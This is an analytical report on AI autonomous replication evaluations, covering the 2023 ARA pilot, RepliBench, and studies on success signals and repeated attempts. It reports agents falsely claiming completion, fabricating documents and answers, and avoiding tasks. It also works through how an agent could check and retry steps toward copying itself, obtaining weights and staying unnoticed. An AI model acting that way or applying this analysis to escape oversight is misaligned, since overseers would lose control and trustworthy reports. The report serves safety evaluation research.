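# How clearly the subtasks of AI autonomous replication signal success, and when repeated attempts can replace reliability

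## Autonomous replication and how its subtasks are tested

In autonomous replication, an AI agent obtains computing power, runs copies of itself on it and keeps them running without human help. This concerns researchers and regulators because a developer can shut down a model on its own servers but has no direct way to shut down copies on someone else's machines. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that require assessment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous replication among eight properties that could contribute to loss of control.

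To replicate in this sense, an agent would have to do many different things, such as renting a server, paying for it and installing a model on it. A component of this work that researchers can test separately is called a subtask. Subtasks differ in difficulty and in how much the agent can find out about its own progress. An agent can tell within seconds whether a server answers a request, but an application for a bank account may sit in a queue for days, and the bank may later reverse its approval. If an agent can recognise success, it can fail many times and keep trying; otherwise it has to get the work right more or less the first time.

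### Agents, attempts and scores

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, rather than only answering questions as an ordinary chatbot does. Most current agents combine a large language model with scaffolding, a program that connects the model to tools. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, describes how the two work together. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt that contains a goal and the kinds of action available. The model writes out its reasoning and then names its next action, such as a terminal command or a click on a web page. The scaffolding executes the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole record back to the model. This cycle repeats until the agent returns an answer, gives up or gets stuck. The agent can learn how its work is going only from the results of its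 actions.

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Testers need to state how many attempts a score allows. Pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 65%.

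The two measures can also give very different results for the same runs. If an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task, its estimated pass@1 is 30%, but it has solved the task under a rule that requires one success in ten. In either case, the test's designers decide what counts as a success, and the agent may never see how its attempts were scored.

### The 2023 pilot

In 2023, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, now the independent organisation METR, ran an early test of these abilities. Kinniment and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, and defined it by four abilities. A system capable of ARA can make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime. It can use money or other resources to get more computing power. It can install its own scaffolding and weights (the numbers, acquired in training, that make a model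 work) on new systems, and improve itself. Finally, it can recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another. This last ability depends partly on the agent's surroundings, because the agent needs some evidence that its strategy is failing.

A system could meet the definition without being able to escape by taking its own weights from its developer. The team wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone else had leaked or stolen the weights, in which case the system would not need to escape.

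The team wrote twelve tasks, chosen so that any agent able to replicate in messy real-world conditions should complete most or all of them. In the easiest, the agent had to search a file system for a password, list the ten most-read BBC articles of the day, or look up an election figure on Wikipedia. In others, it had to create a Bitcoin wallet, make a phone call through an online service, count the dogs in a photograph, or identify a company's new employees. In several tasks closer to replication itself, it had to install an open model on a rented server, write a new language model agent, or make sure that an agent's program would restart after a shutdown. The team considered two tasks nearly as hard as ARA: carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting volunteer and retraining a model to handle longer texts.

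The team tested four agents, three built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Each agent attempted each of the twelve tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. The team also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero to make the results easier to reproduce. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about what the same agents could have achieved with many varied attempts.

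People graded every run as complete, partially complete or not complete, following written instructions for each task. In some runs, overseers also simulated the outcome of actions that would have affected the real world or corrected faults in the browsing tool. They also edited the model's text when it refused to go on, because the team wanted to measure ability rather than willingness.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but they could not recover from difficulties in longer work. The phishing run went on for more than a hundred actions. Early on, the agent researched a different person with the same name as the volunteer and based its message on that research. Later it tried to register with two web hosting companies. A security check stopped it at the first, and at the second it repeatedly clicked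 the wrong element. The agent could see that the registrations had failed, but nothing in the published account suggests that it ever discovered it had researched the wrong person.

Another run shows how one attempt can prevent further attempts. The agent had to ensure that its own scaffolding would restart within five minutes of any interruption. It wrote a restart script that pointed to the wrong location, then tried to test the script by stopping the scaffolding. The machine was running only a simulated copy of the scaffolding. Kinniment and colleagues note that if it had been the real one, the command would have shut the agent down, leaving only the faulty script to restart it.

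The team concluded that its four agents were far from capable of ARA, but it declined to extend that conclusion to the next generation of models. Better scaffolding, further training or larger models could each change the result. One sign of this was that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than a pre-release version, after training unrelated to replication. The pilot's models are now more than three years old and its results are out of date, but its basic method of splitting replication into parts and testing the parts has lasted much better.

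### RepliBench

In April 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body that the UK government set up in 2023, published a much broader set of tests called *RepliBench*. *RepliBench* adapts fault tree analysis, a safety engineering technique that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through everything that would have to happen first. It divides autonomous replication into four domains, then subdivides those until the pieces are small enough to test. The result is 20 task families, each built around one kind of work, with 86 tasks in total.

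| Domain | What the agent has to do | Example of a task family |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Move a set of weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy itself on new systems | Set up working copies across a network of machines, where each copy can do the same in turn |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire the money or computing power that new copies need | Open an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and text-message verification |
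| Persistence | Keep its access to the new machines and avoid coming back under human control | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, following a fixed specification |

Unlike the pilot's definition of ARA, this scheme includes obtaining the weights. It also has no separate domain for noticing failure and adapting, although long tasks of this kind presumably require both.

For safety, AISI ran the tests in a sandbox, a closed environment from which an agent cannot affect outside systems. Where possible, it replaced external services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, with simulated versions. This was a sensible precaution, but a simulated provider responds as its designers arranged, so the tests don't capture later checks that a real provider might make, such as a fraud review a month after an account is opened.

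AISI tested seven leading models and found that none could perform every component. The best model had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when tested on the hardest variants. A pass@10 of 50% does not require much reliability, since an agent can reach it by succeeding on about 7% of independent attempts.

The models did best on subtasks with a well-defined interface. They could navigate computing providers' websites, choose a server of suitable size and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but every model failed the identity check. They also struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments from scratch and to get weights past the more realistic defences. Their strong results were mostly on subtasks where an agent can quickly see whether an action has worked, but these subtasks may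 also be simpler and more familiar to the models. AISI's overall results cannot separate the effect of quick feedback from that of simplicity and familiarity.

Some failures had little to do with task difficulty. AISI saw models report that they had finished a task when they had taken no action. Others noticed that their surroundings were simulated and then refused to continue, or left out a step that seemed ethically doubtful. Some submitted incomplete work or ended a run early despite instructions not to. This behaviour can make a model look less capable than it is. The false reports also show that an agent's own claim of success is poor evidence, so tests need an independent way to check what the agent did.

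### The trend from 2023 to 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI) continued to use part of the benchmark to track progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on this subset. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

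These percentages are on a different scale from the earlier pass@10 results. For the trend, AISI generally estimated pass@1 by running each task ten times per model and averaging the results, so three successes in ten runs counted as 0.3. A score of 60% means that a typical single attempt is more likely to succeed than fail, which is a much stronger result than one success in ten tries. But the tasks vary widely, and a model can reach that average by doing very well on some and badly on others.

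In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were strongest on the early stages of replication, which AISI identifies as obtaining computing power and money. They struggled with the later stages, which are replicating onto the new machines and keeping access to them. An agent in the real world would have to complete the stages in order, so weakness in the later stages could make the whole attempt fail even if the early ones succeeded.

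The figures for that quarter appear to be the latest AISI has published for RepliBench. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 scores don't describe what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### From the parts to the whole

AISI designed RepliBench to support the inference that a model probably cannot replicate autonomously if it cannot perform all the component tasks. A developer could use such a result in an inability-based safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a given harm. But AISI notes in a summary of its later results that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked.

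This caution is reasonable because the tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and separate tests do not require an agent to carry the results of one stage into the next. For example, the 2023 pilot supplied account credentials for most of its tasks, because its agents often failed to create accounts and the team wanted to see how they handled the later steps. An agent on its own would not have this help and would have to stay undetected throughout. A mistake at one stage could also wipe out everything it had gained at the others.

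Inferring inability from failure is safer, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the components are necessary, and AISI limits its claim to its own breakdown of the problem. For example, a model whose weights are already public does not need to extract them, and a human accomplice could deal with an identity check. The second is that the test brought out the model's full ability. AISI acknowledges that its results may understate this ability, because it often had no access to tools for further training and did not always build scaffolding suited to the task. In a separate set of cybersecurity tests, AISI raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points through better scaffolding alone.

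Outside reviewers have also found the evidence thin. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties related to loss of control, which used systems available up to mid-2025. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would carry over to real conditions. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative", based on two studies with opposing results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. Uuk and colleagues warn that their findings are already one generation behind the most capable systems.

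In 2026 researchers also published tests of the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) combined breaking into a machine with copying the model there and starting it up. Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic found in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, while stronger models completed the full sequence in simplified tests. Those tests left out some of the security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, so even a complete run falls short of replication under real conditions.

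## What makes a success signal checkable

The evaluator's score is the verdict that a test's designers record. An agent working on its own has no evaluator, so it must rely on success signals, which are observations it can use to learn whether an attempt achieved its aim. Examples include a reply from a new server, an error message, or a payment that arrives. A test with an exact, automatic score may still give the agent no good success signal.

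### The evaluator's score and the agent's view

This often happens in software work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change large software projects. Automated tests that the agents cannot see determine whether each change works. After an agent had written a change, a second agent built on the same model read the code and estimated the probability that it was correct. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the changes worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

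The reviewing agents' overconfidence would matter less if their estimates still separated working changes from faulty ones, but they barely did. Given one of each, the agents would have rated the working change higher between 51% and 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Newer models may judge better, but these reviewers could only read the code, not run it, so they had little evidence that could settle whether a change worked.

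Testers can also pass their score on to the agent. The AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* documentation describes a standard agent in Inspect, the framework the institute used to build RepliBench. By default, the agent may submit one answer. If the tester allows more, the framework scores each submission and lets the agent continue after a wrong one. In the documentation's example, an agent has three attempts to find a flag, a hidden string of text that proves it has solved a hacking exercise. This setup fairly models a programmer who can rerun a test after each repair, but for other kinds of work it gives the agent feedback it would not get outside the test.

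### The four properties

A subtask is checkable if its success signal has four properties:

- Visible to the agent: the observation reaches the agent itself, as when a server answers the agent's own request.
- Prompt: it arrives in time to affect what the agent does next, as when a mistyped password produces an error within seconds.
- Accurate: it is positive after a success and negative after a failure, with few exceptions, as when a byte-by-byte comparison confirms that a copied file matches the original.
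- Tied to the real aim: it measures what the agent needs, as a bank balance does for an agent that has to pay for servers and a count of website visitors does not.

A check can be accurate without showing whether an attempt achieved its aim. For example, a delivery receipt can correctly show that an email arrived when the sender's aim was to get paid. An inaccurate check causes a different problem, false acceptance, which means passing a failed attempt. The risk grows with the number of attempts, because each failed one is another chance for a false acceptance.

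All four properties come in degrees, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, an accurate verdict that takes a year is little help to an agent whose money runs out in a month.

Wei gives a similar list for AI training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, arguing that a task is easier to train for when people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast and has little noise, a developer can check many solutions at once, and scores show how good each solution is. Speed and low noise correspond to promptness and accuracy. The other conditions reflect the position of a developer, who may have the answer key and thousands of attempts to compare. An agent in the middle of a task may need only a single yes or no, as long as it can see the result.

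If Wei is right, a clear success signal lets an agent correct its mistakes as it works on a subtask, and also lets developers train models on similar tasks beforehand. A high score on such a subtask could come from either the corrections or the training.

### Difficulty and terminal failure

A task can be hard to do but easy to check. Wei's example is sudoku, which can take a long time to solve, although anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Retraining a model to handle longer texts was one of the hardest tasks in the 2023 pilot, yet an agent could test the result by giving the model a long text and reading its output. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei points out that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

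Whether an agent can try again after a failure is also separate from how clearly the failure is signaled. An agent can correct a faulty installation command and run it again, but if a provider closes its account on suspicion of fraud, it may have no second chance there. A terminal failure is one that rules out further attempts. Its signal can be visible, prompt and accurate, as a notice of account closure is, but it arrives too late to be of use. Conversely, an agent can rewrite a business plan as often as it likes without learning whether any version would make money.

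### Three hard cases

A success signal can be visible, prompt and accurate but only loosely tied to the aim of replication, as when a server responds but runs the wrong program. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* counted a run as successful when the copied model answered requests, whether or not it could go on to make another copy. The Claude and GPT agents in that study had no access to their own weights, so they installed an openly available Qwen model instead. This was a sensible substitute for an experiment on copying, but a reply from the new server showed only that some model was running there, not that the agent had copied itself.

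Checking this subtask requires more than a simple reply. RepliBench uses a stricter test, requiring a copy to repeat the task itself. A wrong or broken program would probably fail that test.

A signal is harder to fix when a bank approves an application and later withdraws the approval, because the approval may have been accurate when it arrived. How well it signals success depends on how long the agent needs the account. The approval is most of what an agent needs to make one payment that afternoon. If the agent needs the account for the next year, it can only predict that the account will stay open, and a reversal months later could undo work that depended on it.

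A simulated identity check can give an immediate verdict on every application, while a real provider might pass the case to an employee, refuse without giving a reason or never reply. An agent that improves over several simulated attempts shows that it can use this feedback, but it may not get any outside the test. Whether a subtask counts as checkable therefore has to depend on its real version.

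### Two runs from the 2023 pilot

Kinniment and colleagues describe the restart script and the phishing attack step by step, and both runs show what happens when these properties are missing. In the restart task, an agent built on Claude 1.3 scheduled a script to check for its scaffolding every five minutes and start it if it was missing. But it never looked up where the scaffolding was stored or how to start it, and it guessed the wrong location.

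The computer saved the script without an error, which confirmed that the file existed but not that the script would work. The agent then decided to stop the scaffolding and see whether it came back, a test closely tied to the real aim. Its first command immediately returned an error because the machine lacked the necessary program, and the agent switched to another command.

If the real scaffolding had been running on that machine, the new command would have shut down the agent. The test would have promptly and accurately shown the failure to anyone watching the server, but the agent would no longer have been running to see it or try again. Checking the location first would have exposed the wrong guess at no risk.

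In the phishing run, the GPT-4 agent could delegate work to subagents, which started with no memory of the earlier steps. When it delegated the research, it left out the volunteer's university, and the subagent researched the wrong person. The step appeared to have worked because the research produced plenty of personal detail. Comparing that detail with the original instructions, which named the university, could have revealed the mistake, but the agent carried on without checking.

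The same agent also built an unconvincing imitation of the university's login page. Under the grading instructions, that page alone limited the run to a partial completion at best. The agent could not see this verdict and went on to look for a company to host the page. When it tried to register for hosting, the failures were visible, but the mistaken identity produced no visible sign of trouble. In a real attack, the result might have been silence, which could equally have meant that the recipient was suspicious or had not read the email.

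These are single runs by old models, and Kinniment and colleagues chose the phishing run because it showed interesting abilities and limitations. The runs illustrate how feedback can go wrong, but not how often it does. The studies from 2026 are more useful for estimating that.

### Whether agents notice failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions that it could answer only by calling a tool, such as the balance of a fictional account, and made sure the tool never returned a usable answer. Sometimes the tool reported an error, and sometimes it reported success but returned data that was blanked out, corrupted, out of date or otherwise useless. The main analysis covers 688 of the benchmark's 1,024 questions, which span 16 fictional settings. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value that the data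 could not support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason.

Explicit error messages greatly reduced dishonest responses. Under a typical instruction to base answers on the tool's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest responses after a reported error. When the tool reported success but the value was blanked out, 45.3% of responses were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% when the value was corrupted and 3.5% when the tool's output broke off before the value. Across all types of failure, it was 14.1%.

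The model could often recognise the problem if prompted to look for it. When the researchers added one sentence requiring it to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded, the dishonest share fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. This suggests that whether an agent notices available evidence of failure depends partly on whether it habitually checks for it.

Results on longer tasks are more mixed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Each task had another route to the correct answer. Over 2,100 runs with faults, the agents recovered in 19% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6% to 26%.

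Faults that returned partial data were the most dangerous, and agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of those runs. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When the system refused access to a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1%. To separate the effect of the data from that of the fault, the researchers changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% of runs with an explicit refusal.

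Failed results are most dangerous to an agent when they look like answers, which probably explains why the two studies seem to disagree about incomplete data. It caused few problems in Sethi and colleagues' study, which cut off the response before the requested value and so made the gap obvious, but many in Kaynar and colleagues' study, which returned plausible numbers.

An agent has no reason to retry work that appears to have succeeded. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the faulty call no more than once. Telling them not to invent values reduced overall fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial data, because an instruction to be honest can't correct a mistake the agent hasn't noticed.

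### False reports of completion

An agent can get a clear signal that something has failed and still not report it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) includes ten case studies in which tools or files failed and the agents' logs recorded that information was missing, but the agents still gave confident answers. In the worst cases, they wrote the missing documents themselves, saved them under the requested names and then analysed them as though they were genuine.

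Agents also give misleading reports about work they could have finished but didn't. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files, in 1,140 runs. The files fit within each model's context window, and a file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. For every model, including Claude Fable 5 and the strongest version of GPT-5.6, more than half of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

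These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers designed to make thorough work demanding, so they are not rates for agents in general. But they show that an agent can report its work inaccurately even when it has a complete record of its actions available throughout.

Agents may falsely claim success less often when someone else can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani compared agents' closing messages with the actual records in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could act on the system, it falsely claimed success in 45% and 47% of failed conversations. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, the figure was 3%. As Advani acknowledges, the tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that checking caused the lower rate.

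Agents can also underestimate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) used the same kind of telecom task but had agents label their progress at several stages, then compared each label with the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but no more than 11.5% of the time in between. Most of the wrong labels in between named a stage the agent had already passed. GPT-6 Astra labelled every middle checkpoint correctly once the researchers disregarded a formatting fault, but recognised completed tasks only 48.1% of the time.

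Some agents reported completion too early. In one run, an agent measured an internet speed of 27.5 megabits per second when the target was at least 200, declared the task finished and stopped. In a separate controlled test, when the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some of these agents may have meant that their own part was done, but a program that relied on their reports would have stopped too soon.

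Failing to recognise success is also a problem, because an agent may keep working and undo what it has achieved. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in an environment that they could see only through a camera view, with no message to confirm that an action had worked. Each agent had to decide when it was finished and report the result. Models that completed a similar share of tasks differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in the share they both completed and reported correctly. A model can therefore be good at doing tasks without being equally good at recognising when they are done.

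The false reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) saw during the RepliBench tests were about replication subtasks themselves. AISI treats them as a form of task avoidance, so they may have occurred more because agents were unwilling to do the work than because they couldn't tell it wasn't done. Most of the other studies also measured what agents told a user. An agent pursuing replication for its own purposes might have less reason to exaggerate, but plausible false results could still mislead it, as the runs with partial data show.

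### How the main subtasks compare

The table shows how the four properties apply to subtasks as an agent would encounter them outside a test. The one exception is the captured flag, which exists only in exercises. A dagger (†) marks the author's judgement. The other entries follow from the design of the tests described above.

| Subtask | Visible to the agent | Prompt | Accurate | Tied to the real aim |
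|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing a flag | Yes | Yes† | Yes† | Within the exercise only† |
| Moving weights to another server | Yes† | Yes† | Yes, if the agent compares the files† | Partly: encrypted weights are useless without a key† |
| Renting a server | Yes† | Usually† | Yes† | Mostly, though the provider may close the account† |
| Getting a copied model to respond | Yes | Yes† | Yes, as evidence that a model is running† | Partly: the wrong model may be running |
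| Making a copy that can copy itself | Yes, if the copy reports back† | Slower than a simple reply† | Mostly† | Yes |
| Restarting after an interruption | Only if the agent survives the test | Yes† | Yes† | Yes |
| Passing an identity check | Usually† | Varies† | Usually, on the day of the decision† | Partly: the provider may withdraw approval† |
| Earning money | Yes, for payments received† | Often late† | Partly: customers may reverse payments† | Partly: income may not cover costs† |
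| Going unnoticed | Rarely† | No† | No: silence fits both success and failure† | Weakly: no alarm today does not ensure safety tomorrow† |

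## When repeated attempts can replace reliability

Suppose each of an agent's attempts at a subtask succeeds independently with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows how many attempts are needed to reach a given chance of success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success | Attempts for a 99% chance |
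|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

If an attempt takes a minute, an agent that succeeds only 1% of the time can make 459 attempts in under eight hours. If the attempts are independent, that gives it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so in this ideal case repeated attempts can replace reliability.

The formula assumes that the agent can always tell success from failure. It also assumes that attempts are independent, each with the same chance p of success, and that failures are harmless, so the agent can start again from the same position. Finally, it assumes there is time for all k attempts. Each of these assumptions fails for some part of autonomous replication.

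### False acceptance

A verifier is whatever separates successful attempts from failed ones, such as a test, a server's response, a person or another model. Let t be the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepts, and f the share of failed attempts that it accepts. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it succeeds and is accepted with probability pt, and fails but is accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the agent stops at the first accepted attempt, the chance that this attempt succeeded is pt/(pt + (1 − p)f).

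Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, and the verifier accepts a success with probability t = 0.95 and a failure with probability f = 0.05. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed and the verifier accepts 95 of them. The other 900 fail, but the verifier accepts 45 of those. Of the 140 accepted attempts, 95 are real successes, or about 68%.

More attempts do not raise this figure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of success is the chance that the verifier accepts any attempt, multiplied by the share of accepted attempts that are right. Extra attempts increase only the chance of acceptance. With ten attempts in the example, the agent gets a real success 53% of the time, mistakes a failure for a success 25% of the time, and accepts nothing 22% of the time. With a perfect verifier, it would succeed 65% of the time.

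A less reliable agent needs a better verifier. If p falls to 1% and the verifier stays the same, only 16% of accepted attempts are real successes. For 95% of accepted attempts to be real successes, the verifier must wrongly accept no more than about one failure in 200 when p = 10%, and about one in 2,000 when p = 1%. If a verifier accepts successes and failures at the same rate, the formula reduces to p, and repeated attempts are no better than a single one. The reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study were close to this point because they could barely tell working code from faulty code.

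Repeated attempts are most misleading when the agent can't do the subtask at all. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false acceptance in m attempts as 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the chance per attempt. With α = 5%, an agent that tries an impossible subtask 20 times has a 64% chance of believing it has succeeded. The formula treats α as constant across attempts, but researchers still need to measure whether it is. The paper also criticises agent reliability figures that omit the number of retries.

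An agent usually doesn't know how hard its subtask is, so it has reason to doubt a late success. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that an answer is more likely to be a false acceptance if it passes only after many failures. Suppose half of all subtasks have p = 50% and the other half p = 1%, with the same verifier as before. If the verifier accepts the first attempt, the answer has a 13% chance of being wrong. If it rejects nine attempts and accepts the tenth, that chance is 82%, because a subtask with nine rejections is probably one of the hard ones.

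Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on short programming tasks. They generated many solutions to each task, used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, and then ran much more thorough tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

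Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Many of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and set various penalties for accepting a faulty one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

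Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. On one of the same benchmarks, Iyengar found that the ordinary tests wrongly accepted 1.5% of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The false acceptance rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the verifier, and a rate measured with one model may underestimate the rate for its successor.

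### Coverage and identifiability

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of many attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed that coverage can far exceed usable success. They gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, and up to 250 at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and produced at least one working fix for 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. The extra coverage was usable here because automated tests could identify the working fixes.

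Mathematics problems had no such tests. When the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues tried choosing a final answer by taking the most common one and by using a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly with either method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. In more than half of the problems, neither method selected the right answer, although the model had almost always produced it.

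Current models solve far more of these problems at the first attempt, but better models do not remove one cause of the gap. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove that coverage does not imply identifiability, which requires the available evidence to distinguish a correct attempt from the others. In their construction, an agent draws at random from a set of options, all good except one, and nothing it can observe depends on which one is bad. With 100 options, 99% of its draws are good, but the agent could draw forever without learning to recognise the bad one. An agent that keeps rewriting a business plan faces the same limit, and needs outside evidence, such as customers' payments, to identify a good version.

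A weak signal can be enough if the agent can consult it repeatedly. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that if a judge picks the better of two attempts only slightly more often than chance, the majority verdict of many independent judgments is reliable. If each judgment is right 60% of the time, the majority of 25 judgments is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

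Extra judgments help only if the judges do not all share the same misconception, and real judgments are often far from independent. Iyengar examined eight language models acting as judges of mathematical answers and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. A majority vote of nine judgments accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, slightly more than the 50.7% for a single judgment, and had a negligible effect on final success. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and extra judgments raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

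New information helps a judge choose a working attempt more dependably than repeated opinions do. In one experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a fixed collection of attempted software fixes, which contained a working fix for 79.2% of tasks. A judge with limited information chose a working fix for 67.0% of tasks, compared with 69.6% when it could also consult the surrounding code.

In the main experiment, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0% of tasks in one attempt. At least one of eight attempts worked for 79.0% of tasks, and the selection procedure, which had no access to the official tests, chose a working fix for 76.4%. So imperfect selection can recover most of the benefit of repetition when the evidence is good. In 89% of the tasks that remained unsolved, none of the eight attempts worked, and doubling the number of attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with a working fix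 only to 79.2%.

### Shared causes of failure

That plateau conflicts with the ideal formula, which predicts that coverage will keep rising towards 100%. The formula treats each failure as bad luck, but attempts often fail because the agent has misunderstood the instructions, lacks a necessary tool or can't do the work, and trying again in the same way doesn't fix any of these problems.

Assuming that every problem has the same chance of being solved can greatly overstate what repeated attempts will achieve. In Brown and colleagues' study, the small model Gemma-2B solved competitive programming problems in 0.02% of attempts. If every problem had had that same chance, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86% of them. The actual figure was 7.1%, because the model had a small chance on a few problems and practically none on the rest.

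In a less extreme case from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved about 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

A simple correction is to assume that a subtask is impossible for the agent with probability b, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of success in k attempts is then (1 − b)(1 − (1 − p)^k), which cannot exceed 1 − b. With b = 40% and p = 45%, the average success rate per attempt is 27%, as in Iyengar's example, and ten attempts give just under 60%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the impossible share a blind spot. Checking cannot remove it, because none of the attempts is correct.

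Software agents show the same shortfall. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) compares published results with the success rates expected if attempts were independent. One agent fixed 76.1% of faults at the first attempt, so three independent attempts should have fixed 98.6%, but they fixed only 81.2%. Yang argues that the record of a failed attempt stays in the agent's context and misleads the next one. The comparison can't establish this, because Yang chose the strength of the effect to match the 81.2%. Another agent, which started afresh each time, fell even further short. Its single-attempt rate of 33.2% implied 86.7% after five independent attempts, but it reached only 49.5%. Yang attributes that gap to differences in how hard the tasks were, which could account for part of the first gap too.

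A different model does not necessarily help. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same mathematics problems. Dividing the attempts between them raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

An agent that learns from each failure can also do better than one whose attempts are independent. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) compares two ways of finding which of b options works. An agent that guesses without remembering its earlier guesses needs b attempts on average, while one that crosses off each failed option needs (b + 1)/2. With ten options, the averages are 10 and 5.5, and the second agent is certain to succeed within ten attempts.

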